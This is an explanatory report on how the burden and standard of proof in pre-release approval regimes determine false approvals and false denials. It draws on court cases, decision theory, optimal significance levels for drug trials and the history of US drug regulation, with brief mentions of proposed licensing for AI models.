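# Proof standards for safety approval before release, and the costs of error

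## The two errors, the burden of proof and the standard of proof

Under approval before release, a firm may not sell a product, or a person may not enter or stay in a country, until a public authority has reviewed the evidence and given permission. In the United States, for example, a company must test a new drug on animals and then on people, and get approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), before it can market the drug. Visa and asylum officers make similar decisions about people, and in recent years some researchers, companies and campaign groups have proposed licences of this kind for the most capable AI models. The authority never has complete evidence, so it will sometimes decide wrongly. Who has to prove what, and how convincingly, largely determines which kind of mistake it makes more often.

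For products, this is usually called approval regulation. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, define it as a regulator's combined power to make a firm run tests before going further and to use the results to forbid some or all of what the firm wanted to do next. Many rules grant only one of these powers. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in 2023 and President Trump later revoked, required developers of certain large AI models to report test results to the government but did not make release depend on them. The combination matters because a firm will follow the regulator's instructions on how to test if the results are its only way to market. Carpenter and Ezell add that most of the cost of such a regime comes from the experiments and very little from the agency's decision. The regime also requires, among other things, a product that the regulator can identify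 and tests that it can observe.

### Two ways to be wrong

An authority makes a false approval when it approves a product or person it should have refused, and a false denial when it refuses or delays one it should have approved. For example, a good drug that reaches patients two years late was falsely denied for those two years.

| | The authority approves | The authority refuses or delays |
|---|---|---|
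| The product or person should get through | Correct approval | False denial |
| The product or person should not get through | False approval | Correct refusal |

The authority chooses the column, but the row depends on facts that nobody knows for certain on the day of the decision, such as whether the drug helps more than it harms or whether this person would be in danger at home. Hilary Evans Cameron, a law professor who studies Canadian refugee hearings, describes the same two errors for a single allegation in Forced Migration Review's *The failures of a 'model' system*: the adjudicator may reject a true one or accept a false one. Anglo-American criminal law famously treats punishing the innocent as the worse of its two errors, as in William Blackstone's maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. An approval authority also needs to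 decide which error is worse, and can do so by comparing their consequences.

The statistical terms "false positive" and "false negative" can be confusing here because a "positive" is whatever the test was looking for.

| Test | What a positive result indicates | A false positive | Effect if the authority acts on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug trial for benefit | The drug works | A useless drug passes | False approval |
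| Drug trial for liver damage | The drug is toxic | A harmless drug fails | False denial |
| Test of an AI model for a dangerous capability | The model has the capability | A harmless model fails | False denial |

A company's file on a single drug can thus contain some false positives that favor approval and others that favor denial. If a regulator promises "fewer false positives", a listener thinking of trials for benefit will expect stricter approval, while one thinking of tests for dangerous capabilities will expect looser approval. From here on, this report uses "false approval" and "false denial", because these terms name each error by its effect and mean the same thing whatever the test.

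### Default, burden and standard

The default is what happens if nobody proves anything. For a new drug, that means no sale. For most new software, it means release.

The burden of proof determines which side loses when the evidence does not settle the question. The standard of proof is how strong the evidence must be for the side with the burden to win. FindLaw's *Burden of Proof* notes that people sometimes use "burden of proof" to mean the standard.

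Justice Sandra Day O'Connor (2005) of the U.S. Supreme Court distinguished two parts of the burden of proof in *Schaffer v. Weast*, a dispute over special education. The burden of persuasion determines who loses if the evidence is closely balanced, while the burden of production determines who has to come forward with evidence at a given point. *A Logical Analysis of Burdens of Proof* puts the standard for production much lower than the standard for persuasion. Even so, a plaintiff who has the burden loses if no evidence is presented at all, according to *Burdens of Proof in Civil Litigation*, which uses "burden of proof" to mean roughly the burden of production.

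The duty to produce evidence and the duty to persuade can fall on different sides. A law might deny a licence to any firm that files no test results, but require the authority to approve once the file is complete unless it can show a danger. The default is then no release, and the firm has the duty to produce. The authority has the duty to persuade, so a complete file with evenly balanced evidence leads to release.

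*Schaffer* shows that the burden of persuasion alone can decide a case. Brian Schaffer's parents thought that a Maryland school district's education plan for their disabled son was inadequate, so they enrolled him in a private school and asked for the cost back. After a three-day hearing, an administrative law judge found the evidence close, put the burden on the parents and ruled for the district. A federal court then moved the burden to the district. The administrative law judge reconsidered the case, found the evidence in "equipoise" (evenly balanced) and ruled for the parents. The Supreme Court then put the burden back on the side asking for relief, following the ordinary American rule that whoever wants to change the present state of affairs has to justify the change.

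O'Connor conceded that the parents' best argument was that the schools held the information. She answered that the statute already let parents see the schools' records and get an independent evaluation at public expense. In effect, the parents bore the burden of persuasion, but the schools had to give them much of the evidence.

The U.S. Department of Labor once applied the opposite rule, called "true doubt", to compensation claims under its programmes for black lung disease and for longshore and harbour workers. If the evidence was evenly balanced, the claimant won. Justice O'Connor described the rule in a 1994 opinion that rejected it.

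The dispute in the U.S. Supreme Court case *E.M.D. Sales, Inc. v. Carrera* (2025) was only about the standard of proof. Sales representatives for a food distributor had sued for overtime pay. The law exempts outside salesmen, and settled law made the employer prove that the exemption applied. The lower courts required "clear and convincing" proof. The Supreme Court left the burden on the employer but held that "more likely than not" was enough, and it sent the case back.

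Burden and standard do interact, though. O'Connor remarked that very few cases end in a true balance, and under a "more likely than not" standard the burden indeed does little except break ties. A higher standard gives it much more to decide. Suppose the evidence makes it 60% likely that a product is safe:

- A firm that has to show safety as more likely than not gets its approval.
- A firm that has to show safety at 75% does not.
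- If the authority has to show danger at 75%, the product goes on sale, and it would still go on sale if the evidence made it only 30% likely to be safe.

So "a high standard of proof" describes a strict regime or a lax one, depending on who has to meet it.

### The usual legal standards

A standard of proof could in principle be set anywhere between even odds and certainty. Clermont observes in *Procedure's Magical Number Three* that in practice the law has settled on three: preponderance of the evidence (more likely than not), clear and convincing evidence, and proof beyond a reasonable doubt. The U.S. Supreme Court explained in *Addington v. Texas* (1979) that the choice among them allocates the risk of error between the two sides. Preponderance splits that risk roughly equally. A higher standard shifts it towards the side with the burden of proof, which is why the Court has called the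 reasonable-doubt standard a prime instrument against convictions that rest on factual error.

*Legal Standards By The Numbers* (2016) reports how 124 judges, nearly all from state trial courts, expressed legal standards as percentages. They answered between 2007 and 2012.

| Standard | Where American courts apply it | Judges' mean answer | Standard deviation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preponderance of the evidence | Most civil suits | 54.4% | 5.4 |
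| Clear and convincing evidence | Involuntary psychiatric commitment, ending parental rights, removing citizenship | 73.4% | 10.6 |
| Beyond a reasonable doubt | Criminal conviction | 90.1% | 7.0 |

These figures are rough, because the judges were a convenience sample from training conferences and a judge's answer on a questionnaire may not match what he or she does at trial. The average for reasonable doubt has at least been stable across surveys. Rita Simon and Linda Mahan's survey of around 1970 gave 8.9 out of 10, and McCauliff's 1982 survey of federal judges gave 90.3%. But individual judges disagreed widely. About a third of Simon and Mahan's judges put reasonable doubt at 100%, a third at 90 or 95%, and a third at 80%. McCauliff concluded that the verbal standards were ambiguous enough to confuse the people who had to apply them.

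Courts still mostly resist such numbers. Judge Richard Posner wrote in 1988 that numerical probabilities help in investment, gambling and science but are unlikely to help a jury. In 2004, however, the District of Columbia's appeal court relied on Simon and Mahan's survey when it threw out a robbery finding that rested on one eyewitness, who had put her certainty at "seven or eight" out of ten. The dissenting judge called the effort to quantify reasonable doubt a search for "fool's gold".

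Some evidence suggests that stating the standard as a probability would help. *Defining the Standard of Proof in Jury Instructions*, a review of research on jurors, found that verdicts for plaintiffs fell as the standard rose when the instructions gave a probability, but did not respond as intended when the instructions used only words. However, in one experiment with 645 students, different verbal definitions of reasonable doubt did shift verdicts.

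A standard of proof also discards information once it is met. Canadian adjudicators first accept as fact each allegation they find probably true, then assess the claimant's risk from those facts. Evans Cameron compares this to reasoning that a wild mushroom is probably a chanterelle, therefore it is a chanterelle, and chanterelles are safe to eat. But "probably" might mean 55% or 95%, and anyone about to eat the mushroom would want to know which. The problem gets worse as the number of allegations grows. Two independent allegations that are each 60% likely would both be accepted as fact, although the chance that both are true is 36%.

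### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, an authority receives 1,000 applications, of which 900 are acceptable and 100 are not. A real authority would not know these figures, but they let us count the errors. The authority scores each application on a test and approves those above a cut-off. Acceptable applications tend to score higher, but the two groups' scores overlap.

| Version | False denials | False approvals |
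|---|---|---|
| Original cut-off: passes 95% of acceptable and 10% of unacceptable | 45 | 10 |
| Stricter cut-off: passes 70% and 1% | 270 | 1 |
| Original cut-off, 200 files inconclusive, burden on the applicant | 216 | 8 |
| Original cut-off, 200 files inconclusive, burden on the authority | 36 | 28 |
| Better evidence: passes 98% and 2% | 18 | 2 |

With the original cut-off, the authority wrongly refuses 5% of the 900 acceptable applications, which is 45, and wrongly approves 10% of the 100 unacceptable ones, which is 10. Raising the cut-off prevents nine false approvals but adds 225 false denials, or 25 for each false approval prevented. It also raises the share of refused applications that were acceptable from a third (45 of 135) to almost three quarters (270 of 369). Whether the change is worthwhile depends on the costs of the two errors.

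Suppose that 200 of the 1,000 files are inconclusive at the original cut-off. They contain the same mix as the rest, 180 acceptable and 20 unacceptable, and the official judges each file on its own evidence, without considering that 90% of applications in general are acceptable. The other 800 files produce 36 false denials and 8 false approvals, whoever has the burden of proof. The burden alone decides the 200 inconclusive files, since the test, the cut-off and the applications stay the same. If the applicant has the burden, the authority refuses all 200, which adds 180 false denials. If the authority has it, all 200 are approved, which adds 20 false approvals.

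Unlike either rule, better evidence can reduce both errors at once. Because the two groups overlap, moving the cut-off reduces one error only by increasing the other. A more informative test, such as a larger trial or a more accurate measurement, shrinks the overlap. If the new test passes 98% of the acceptable applications and 2% of the unacceptable ones, false denials fall from 45 to 18 and false approvals from 10 to 2. But more testing usually takes longer, and under a default of no release, every acceptable product that waits for the better result is a false denial in the meantime.

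## Setting the standard from the costs of error

In the example above, the stricter cut-off is worth adopting only if one false approval does more damage than 25 false denials. An authority that can estimate that ratio, even roughly, can work out how strong the evidence should be.

### The required probability

Let L be the loss from approving an unacceptable product, and B the benefit lost by denying an acceptable one. Let p be the probability, given all the evidence, that the product is acceptable. Correct decisions cause no loss.

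If the authority approves, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, so its expected loss is (1 − p)L. If it refuses, it is wrong with probability p, so its expected loss is pB. Approval is the better choice when (1 − p)L is smaller than pB, which rearranges to:

**p > L/(L + B)**

Only the ratio of L to B matters, so the two losses can be measured in lives, dollars or any other unit, as long as it is the same for both.

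| Loss from a false approval, relative to a false denial | Required probability that the product is acceptable | Tolerated chance that it is not |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 10 to 1 | 0.909 | 9.1% |
| 1,000 to 1 | 0.999 | 0.1% |

The middle row uses Blackstone's ratio. His maxim is about numbers of people, but it also gives a ratio of losses if convicting one innocent person is exactly as bad as letting ten guilty people go. The required probability of guilt is then 10/11, or about 90.9%, very near the 90.1% that American judges gave on average for reasonable doubt. Their average of 73.4% for clear and convincing evidence corresponds to a ratio of about 2.8 to 1. A court that followed the ten-to-one rule would not necessarily free ten guilty people for each innocent person it convicted, because the actual numbers also depend on how many defendants are guilty and how good the evidence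 is.

The rule assumes that the authority must approve or reject each application immediately, but an authority can sometimes wait or approve in part. The rule also treats the set of applications as fixed, although firms consider the threshold when deciding what to submit.

### Adding a prior and a test result

The probability p combines the authority's belief before the test, called the prior, with the evidence from the test. The arithmetic is simplest in odds, the probability that the product is acceptable divided by the probability that it is not. The rule is to approve when the odds exceed L/B.

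Bayes' theorem gives the odds after a test as the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the test result is if the product is acceptable than if it is not. So the authority should approve when:

**likelihood ratio > (L/B) ÷ prior odds**

In the earlier example, 900 of 1,000 applications were acceptable, so the prior odds were 9. The original cut-off passed 95% of the acceptable applications and 10% of the others, so the likelihood ratio of a pass is 9.5. The odds after a pass are therefore 85.5, or a probability of 98.8%, which is high enough to approve at a cost ratio of 10 to 1 but not at 1,000 to 1. The stricter cut-off passed 70% of the acceptable applications and 1% of the others, so a pass raises the odds to 630, which is still too low at 1,000 to 1. An authority with that cost ratio would have to refuse all 1,000 applications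 if it could rely only on these two cut-offs.

*A decision-theoretic approach to Bayesian clinical trial design* derives a rule of the same form and points out that priors and error costs are interchangeable in it. Halving the prior odds has the same effect as doubling L/B. Someone who sees only a strict threshold therefore cannot tell whether the authority thinks most products are bad or thinks bad products are very harmful.

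### Why a significance level is a different thing

Drug trials normally use a fixed significance level, which is the chance of passing an ineffective drug. By convention, it is 2.5% in a one-sided test, which looks only for benefit. Designers then recruit enough patients to reach a certain power, which is the chance of passing an effective drug. A common minimum is 80%.

The 2.5% standard is the probability that a useless drug passes, so it doesn't follow that a drug which passes has a 97.5% chance of working. To calculate that chance, the authority also needs a prior probability that the drug works. With 80% power, the likelihood ratio of a pass is 0.80/0.025, or 32, so a pass multiplies the prior odds that the drug works by 32.

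| Prior probability that the drug works | Probability after a pass at 2.5% with 80% power |
|---|---|
| 50% | 97% |
| 10% | 78% |
| 1% | 24% |

*The Burden of the "False-Negatives" in Clinical Development* gives more realistic inputs. It assumes that 25 of every 100 treatments entering mid-stage (phase II) trials are effective, and that those trials have a 5% significance level and 50% power. On average, 12.5 effective treatments and 3.75 ineffective ones pass, so 23% of the treatments that pass are ineffective, even though the significance level is 5%. The paper assumes that the final (phase III) trials have a combined significance level of 0.25% and 90% power, so they remove nearly all of the remaining ineffective treatments. But the two stages together also reject 13.75 of the 25 effective treatments.

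A fixed significance level also implies different cost ratios in trials of different sizes. Suppose a drug has a 50% prior probability of working as hoped, and its result lands exactly on the 2.5% cut-off. In a trial with 80% power, a drug that works as hoped is 4.8 times as likely as a useless one to produce that result, so approval makes sense if a false approval costs less than 4.8 times as much as a false denial. In a larger trial with 95% power, the ratio is only 1.8. With 99% power, a useless drug is about twice as likely to produce the same result, because a drug that worked as hoped would almost always have done much better.

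*Reinterpretation of the results of randomized clinical trials* reads the usual error rates of 5% and 20% as a judgement that missing a real effect is a quarter as serious as accepting a false one. This treats the ratio of error rates as a ratio of costs. With a 50% prior and a one-sided test, those rates minimise expected loss when the cost ratio is about 2.7 to 1, not 4 to 1.

### Significance levels for 25 diseases

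In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) derived the significance level from the costs of error, which they measured as harms to health, not money.

In their model, n patients in a trial get the new drug and another n get a placebo or the existing treatment. The drug either improves the outcome by one eighth of a standard deviation or has no benefit and causes side effects. They assume the side effects as a worst case, since an ineffective drug may be harmless.

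| | Loss if refused | Loss if approved | Loss during the trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| The drug does not work | 0 | N × c₁ | n × c₁ |
| The drug works | N × c₂ | 0 | n × γ × N × c₂ |

Here N is the number of people with the disease, c₁ is the harm to each patient who takes a useless drug, and c₂ is the harm to each patient who goes without a working one. In the notation above, L is N × c₁ and B is N × c₂.

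The last column shows the harm done by gathering evidence. If the drug is useless, the n patients who take it in the trial suffer its side effects. If it works, each additional patient delays the drug for everyone with the disease. Montazerhodjat and Lo set γ, the share of the total benefit lost for each additional patient per arm, at 0.00004. The delay from a trial with 1,000 patients per arm therefore does 4% as much harm as never approving the drug.

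They gave each possibility a prior of 50%, in keeping with the principle that a trial is ethical only while experts are unsure which treatment is better.

They set c₂ to the severity of each disease, estimated from the U.S. Burden of Disease Study 2010. To calculate severity, they added deaths to years lived with disability, then divided by deaths plus the number of people living with the disease. The study weights each year of disability between 0 (full health) and 1 (death); mild anemia counts as 0.005 and terminal cancer without medication as 0.519. They set c₁ to 0.07 for every drug, the result of applying the same formula to the figures for adverse effects of medical treatment.

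The last step is to choose the trial's size and its cut-off together. In a trial of a given size, an ineffective drug scores zero on average and an effective one scores a positive number m. The cut-off that minimises expected loss is m/2 + ln(c₁/c₂)/m. If the two errors are equally costly, the logarithm is zero and the cut-off is halfway between the two averages. If false denials cost more, the cut-off is lower. A larger trial increases m, which makes effective drugs easier to tell from ineffective ones, but it also adds to the losses during the trial. Montazerhodjat and Lo looked for the size and cut-off with the lowest total expected loss.

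The figure for pancreatic cancer is 1,027 patients per arm. The halfway point is 1.42, and the cost term lowers the cut-off to 0.59, compared with the conventional 1.96. The table shows four of the 25 diseases, and the cost ratios and required probabilities follow from the paper's severity figures.

| Disease | Severity (c₂) | L/B | Required probability | Patients per arm | Optimal significance level | Power |
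|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 0.10 | 9.0% | 1,027 | 27.9% | 98.8% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 0.14 | 12.5% | 1,300 | 16.6% | 98.7% |
| HIV/AIDS | 0.10 | 0.70 | 41.2% | 2,087 | 2.8% | 98.3% |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.40 | 58.3% | 2,414 | 1.2% | 98.2% |

The optimal level was above 2.5% for 20 of the 25 diseases. The exceptions were prostate cancer, breast cancer, diabetes, chronic kidney disease and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. The journal version, *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019), replaced the two headline figures with ranges of 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer. The 16.6% figure for cirrhosis is from 2015.

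The pancreatic figure is less reckless than it looks, because the prior is 50% and the required probability is only 9%. The rule would therefore approve the drug without a trial. The trial serves to catch drugs that do badly, so in effect the burden of proof has moved to whoever wants to refuse approval. Montazerhodjat and Lo report that with a prior of 60%, the optimal level rises to 51.2%, which means a useless drug would pass more often than not.

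The prostate figure is strict mostly because the trial is large. The two errors cost nearly the same, and with exactly equal costs and the same 2,414 patients per arm, the level would still be 1.5%.

These results depend heavily on the model counting the entire burden of the disease as the loss from refusing a drug, although the drug's assumed benefit is only an eighth of a standard deviation. If a working drug would remove a tenth of the burden of pancreatic cancer, the cost ratio would rise from 0.1 to about 1, and the required probability from 9% to 50%. The optimal significance level would then be roughly 4.5%, the level for pneumonia from respiratory syncytial virus, which has a severity of 0.07 and a patient population of similar size. The model also assumes that every useless drug is harmful, which lowers the optimal level. The general finding that deadlier diseases justify looser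 tests holds despite both assumptions, but the 27.9% figure depends too much on them to be written into a regulation.

### Asking patients about the losses

Chaudhuri, Adamson and colleagues (2023), in *Patient-Centered Clinical Trial Design for Heart Failure Devices via Bayesian Decision Analysis*, based the losses on patients' preferences instead of disease statistics. A survey had asked people with heart failure to choose between hypothetical devices with different benefits and risks, and their choices showed how much extra risk they would accept for a given amount of extra life.

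The baseline device, if it works, adds a year of life with marked limits on physical activity. Whether or not it works, it raises the 30-day death rate by 0.5 percentage points and the complication rate by 10 points. By the patients' own valuations, a false approval of this device is 3.52 times as harmful as a false denial. With a 50% prior probability that the device works and a trial fixed at 600 patients per arm, the optimal significance level is 3.2% and the power is 83.2%, close to the conventional 2.5% and 80%.

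That agreement with convention is sensitive to the assumed benefit. If the device adds 0.8 years of life instead of one, L/B rises to 36.26 and the optimal level falls to 0.4%. At 0.7 years, patients would not want the device even if it worked, so there is nothing to test. L/B changes this much because B, the loss from a false denial, is the benefit of the extra life minus the added risk. When the two are nearly equal, B is close to zero, and a small change in either has a large effect on L/B.

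Device makers and the FDA paid for the study, and several of its authors worked for them.

### Who chooses the prior

A company that may choose its own prior can choose an optimistic one. This now matters in practice at the FDA, which published draft guidance on Bayesian methods for drug trials in January 2026. The FDA had never prohibited these methods. According to Undark's *Why the FDA Is Embracing Old Math for New Drugs* (2026), companies wanted to know what to expect, so the FDA promised them guidance in 2022 as part of a law on the fees they pay for drug reviews.

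In *FDA Draft Guidance for the Use of Bayesian Methods in Clinical Trials*, Gelman, van Zwet and Więcek say the main change is that the FDA no longer insists on a fixed significance level when a company uses an informative prior, one that brings in real information from outside the trial. The company may propose another criterion for success, including one that weighs risks against benefits. If the prior carries no information, the old requirement stays. Gelman and his colleagues welcome the change but acknowledge the worry that companies could choose favorable priors. They want companies to state the prior clearly, show how much it affects the result, and agree on the success criteria in advance.

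Scott Evans, Thomas Fleming, Holly Janes and Lori Dodd were warier, warning that an analysis could lose objectivity when the sponsor or investigator supplies the prior, and that it could rely on assumptions nobody can verify. Andrew Gelman replied in a blog post, *Why and how to do Bayes for clinical trials* (2026), that a bad prior can produce a bad conclusion, but that a prior rests on evidence too and reviewers can inspect it. A reader objected that the real problem was a conflict of interest, and that the FDA should tell the company which prior to use. Gelman answered that companies already choose the statistical model and the effect size used to plan the trial, so they may also choose the prior if they justify it. He agreed that letting them choose without limits or vetting would be a conflict of interest.

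Incentives may bias the priors that a company and a reviewer claim, but the two often need to agree only on whether the prior is above a threshold. Suppose a false approval costs ten times as much as a false denial, and a drug passes a trial that a safe drug is 32 times as likely to pass as an unsafe one. Approval is then right only if the prior probability that the drug is safe was above 24%. A company that claims 60% and a reviewer who believes 30% can both support approval. If the reviewer believes 15%, they disagree about approval because they disagree about whether the prior is above 24%.

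### Whose losses count

L and B are totals across patients who differ in their tolerance for risk. In the heart failure survey, a significance level of 9.4% would best serve the more risk-tolerant patients, who more often already had a cardiac device. For the risk-averse patients, the baseline device is not worth having even if it works, and the rule would reject it without a trial. A single threshold will be wrong for one of these groups. Chaudhuri and colleagues say the calculation has to account for the relative size of the groups. This gives a defensible average but does not compensate the group that loses.

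Cautious patients can decline a medical product that has been approved, but refusing approval denies it to patients who would accept the risk. This is one reason to favor risk-tolerant patients when setting the standard, provided that patients know the risks. The argument does not apply when the harm falls on people who did not choose the product.

The official who decides also stands to lose from an error. Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2015), in *Regulating Ambiguous Risks*, argue that the FDA gives far too much weight to errors of commission compared with errors of omission, and that its wish to avoid blame makes this worse. An official who bases L in the L/(L + B) rule on their own losses will be stricter than the public interest requires. Montazerhodjat and Lo suggest that an advisory board of patients, possibly joined by doctors, companies and others, openly estimate the costs of both kinds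 of error. The FDA alone would still decide, so that no party could game the result.

### Losses that nobody can price

Every approval threshold implies how many delayed cures equal one death from a bad drug, even though many people would refuse to state a number. Montazerhodjat and Lo worked backwards from a conventional trial with a 2.5% significance level and 90% power. In their model, it is the best design for a disease with a severity of 0.02 and about 17,500 patients, which is milder than any of the 25 diseases they studied. An agency that uses the same trial for pancreatic cancer makes a trade-off without deliberately choosing it.

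This answers the objection that assigning values to errors is optional, but it does not determine the right values. An honest estimate of L/B may easily be off by a factor of ten.

| Best guess of L/B | Required probability if the true ratio is ten times lower | At the best guess | If it is ten times higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.091 | 0.500 | 0.909 |
| 10 | 0.500 | 0.909 | 0.990 |
| 100 | 0.909 | 0.990 | 0.999 |
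| 1,000 | 0.990 | 0.999 | 0.9999 |

If the best guess for the ratio is 1 to 1, a tenfold uncertainty in either direction means the required probability could be anywhere from 9% to 91%, which is practically no standard at all. The uncertainty still matters further down the table, where the required probabilities are all close to 1, because each tenfold rise in the ratio requires a likelihood ratio ten times as large. For a drug with the effect assumed by Montazerhodjat and Lo, that means about 590 more patients per arm on average.

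An authority can still use the rule if it can estimate L/B only as a range. Suppose it thinks that L/B lies between 5 and 50, so the required probability lies between 83% and 98%. It should approve a product that is 99% likely to be acceptable and refuse one that is 70% likely, wherever in the range the ratio falls. At 95%, the decision depends on the exact ratio, so the authority has to decide by the burden of proof. The same method works when experts can give only a range for p.

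### One catastrophe against many benefits

If a false approval could cause an unlimited loss, L/(L + B) equals 1 and no product can qualify. A very large finite loss has nearly the same effect. A critic can therefore block any product by describing a large enough loss.

One reply is that most bad products do not cause catastrophes, so L should be averaged over all bad products. Suppose a false denial and an ordinary false approval each cost 1, and a few bad products cause a disaster that costs a million more.

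| Chance that a bad product causes the disaster | Average L | Required probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 2 | 0.667 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 11 | 0.917 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 101 | 0.990 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,001 | 0.999 |

Averaging keeps the rule from giving absurd results, but the answer now depends almost entirely on the estimated probability of catastrophe. If nobody can say whether that probability is one in a thousand or one in a million, the result is also a guess. Refusing approval can be catastrophic too. Refusing a good vaccine during a pandemic could do as much harm as approving a bad one, so a comparison that counts only the disasters that follow approval is biased.

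An authority can instead set a ceiling on the chance of disaster and apply the cost rule only to products that stay below it. The ceiling is still a value judgement, but it is visible, and people can contest it without agreeing on how bad a catastrophe would be. If the ceiling were one disaster in a million uses, a firm that relied on counting alone would need about three million independent uses without a disaster to show with 95% confidence that its product was below it. Few products have that record before release, so the case for such a low risk has to rest mainly on an understanding of how the product could fail.

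## What drug and device approval shows about the two errors

American drug law is an unusually long record of what happens when a government changes who has to prove what. Congress made such changes in 1938 and 1962, and economists and pharmacologists have argued since the early 1970s over whether the second did more harm than good.

### How the burden moved

Under the Pure Food and Drugs Act of 1906, a company could sell a drug without government approval. The government then had to prove in court that the drug was adulterated or falsely labeled, and proof of harm alone was not enough. In 1937, a Tennessee company dissolved an antibacterial drug in diethylene glycol, which is poisonous, and sold it as Elixir Sulfanilamide. It killed more than 100 people. The FDA had legal grounds to seize the product only because "elixir" falsely implied that it contained alcohol.

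The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 required companies to file evidence that a new drug was safe before they sold it. But an application took effect automatically unless the FDA rejected it within sixty days, as Seidman explains in *The Politics of Policy Analysis*, a 1977 essay on the fight over drug regulation. So the company had the burden of production, but if the agency was slow or undecided, the drug went on sale. The FDA also could not demand evidence of effectiveness. It did consider effectiveness informally for lifesaving drugs because, as Commissioner Larrick later said, a dictionary definition of "safety" would have taken insulin off the market.

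This was the law when Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, held up an application for the sedative thalidomide because she thought the testing inadequate. In Europe, thousands of women who had taken the drug gave birth to babies with malformed limbs. The drug also reached patients in the United States, because the 1938 law exempted research from review. According to Seidman, doctors had received more than 2.5 million "experimental" tablets and given them to about 20,000 patients. Women who took these tablets early in pregnancy gave birth to ten deformed babies.

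The FDA was still reviewing thalidomide when the harm emerged, though people often say it had already rejected the drug. The Cato Institute (2024), a libertarian think tank, points this out and quotes two drug researchers who believed that thalidomide would have passed even under the stricter law that followed.

That law, the Kefauver-Harris Amendments of 1962, mostly addressed a different problem, expensive new drugs of doubtful benefit. Senator Estes Kefauver had been holding hearings on them since 1959, and thalidomide gave his bill the support it had lacked. Companies now had to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe. The FDA gained control over testing on people, and Congress removed the deadline, so a company could no longer sell a new drug while the agency was undecided.

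The statute requires "substantial evidence" that a drug is effective. Mondaq's *FDA Emphasizes Totality-of-the-evidence Approach In Revised “substantial Evidence” Draft Guidance* quotes the statutory definition of this as "adequate and well-controlled investigations" from which qualified experts could "fairly and responsibly" conclude that the drug has its claimed effect. Unlike the courtroom standards, this definition specifies a kind of evidence and lets the experts decide how probable the effect must be. The FDA long took the plural "investigations" to mean at least two trials.

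Drug companies came to submit far more evidence. Seidman reports that Parke-Davis submitted 27 pages for a new product in 1938, 430 for one in 1958, and about 72,000, in 167 volumes, for the anesthetic ketamine in 1968.

An FDA lawyer told Seidman that thalidomide would be on the market if it cured leukemia. He was nearly right. The FDA approved it in 1998 for a complication of leprosy and in 2006 for multiple myeloma, another blood cancer, with strict controls to keep it from pregnant women. Approving the same drug can be an error when it is meant as a sedative and correct when it is meant to treat cancer.

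### Four burdens in one agency

Congress extended the approval requirement to medical devices in 1976 but made it much lighter for most of them. In 1994, it put the burden of proof for dietary supplements on the government rather than the manufacturer.

| Product | If nobody proves anything | Who has to prove what |
|---|---|---|
| New drug | No sale | The maker: safety, and effectiveness by substantial evidence |
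| High-risk device, such as a new heart valve | No sale | The maker: reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness |
| Device resembling one already sold | No sale | The maker: "substantial equivalence" to the older device |
| Dietary supplement | Sale | The government: a significant or unreasonable risk of illness or injury |

For a device in the third row, the maker proves that it resembles an older device. That device may itself have reached the market by resembling a still older one, and nobody may ever have tested any of them in a clinical trial. In the terms of the previous section, the law gives the new device a high prior because of the devices it resembles. This usually saves a lot of pointless testing, but small changes can add up. DePuy brought a metal-on-metal artificial hip to market by this route and recalled it in 2010, when about one in eight patients had needed it replaced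 within five years.

For supplements, the burden of proof falls on the FDA, which has less information than the maker. The maker does not have to run any trials, and the FDA has to build its case from reports of injuries. The FDA did not ban supplements containing ephedra, a stimulant sold for weight loss, until 2004, after years of reports of heart attacks, strokes and deaths. An appeals court upheld the ban in 2006.

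The consequences of error explain only part of the variation in this table. A failed heart valve is worse than a useless vitamin, so it makes sense to require more evidence for the valve. But whether a substance counts as a drug or a supplement depends largely on the claims on its label, which don't affect how toxic it is.

### Did the 1962 law cost more than it saved?

*An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (Peltzman, 1973) was the first serious attempt to measure false denials under the new law. It counted new chemical entities, which are drugs with an active ingredient that nobody had sold before. Companies introduced an average of 41.5 a year in the United States from 1951 to 1962, and 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970.

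To estimate what would have happened without the law, Peltzman built a model in which companies develop more drugs when they expect a larger market and fewer when many drugs already exist. He fitted it to data from 1948 to 1962, and it predicted about 41 new drugs a year for the years after, so he attributed the whole drop to the law.

A drop in the number of new drugs could still be good for patients if the missing ones were useless. Peltzman reasoned that if salesmen had been fooling doctors before 1962, demand for new drugs should have fallen as doctors learned from experience. He compared demand shortly after a drug's introduction with demand four years later and found little change. Seidman summarizes Peltzman's estimates as about $100 million a year saved on ineffective drugs, against $300–400 million lost from fewer drugs and less information and another $50 million lost from weaker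 competition. Peltzman compared the net loss to a 5–10% tax on drug purchases.

His most damaging claim was that the results would have been much the same if Congress had set a quota on new drugs, which would have kept out good and bad drugs alike. In terms of the earlier worked example, he was arguing that the FDA had raised the cut-off on a test that could not tell acceptable drugs from unacceptable ones.

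The evidence for this claim is weaker than the evidence for the drop. Peltzman checked it against several expert judgments, including evaluations by the American Medical Association. Using the AMA evaluations, he classed 8 of 80 drugs from 1960–62 as ineffective or unproven, compared with 2 of 94 from 1964–70. This fall from 10% to 2% is what a working test would produce. Peltzman answered that the money wasted on poor drugs had fallen only about as fast as the benefit from new drugs in general. With only ten such drugs, the data can't really rule out either reading.

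The FDA attacked the study at Senate hearings in 1973. Its first objection, that the decline had begun before the law, has some merit. Introductions of new drugs fell from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the law passed. Peltzman's model accounted for that fall and predicted that introductions would have recovered without the law. His conclusion depends on that prediction, and a model with three explanatory variables and fifteen years of data is a weak basis for it. Companies may also have run out of easy discoveries, or become more careful after thalidomide regardless of the law.

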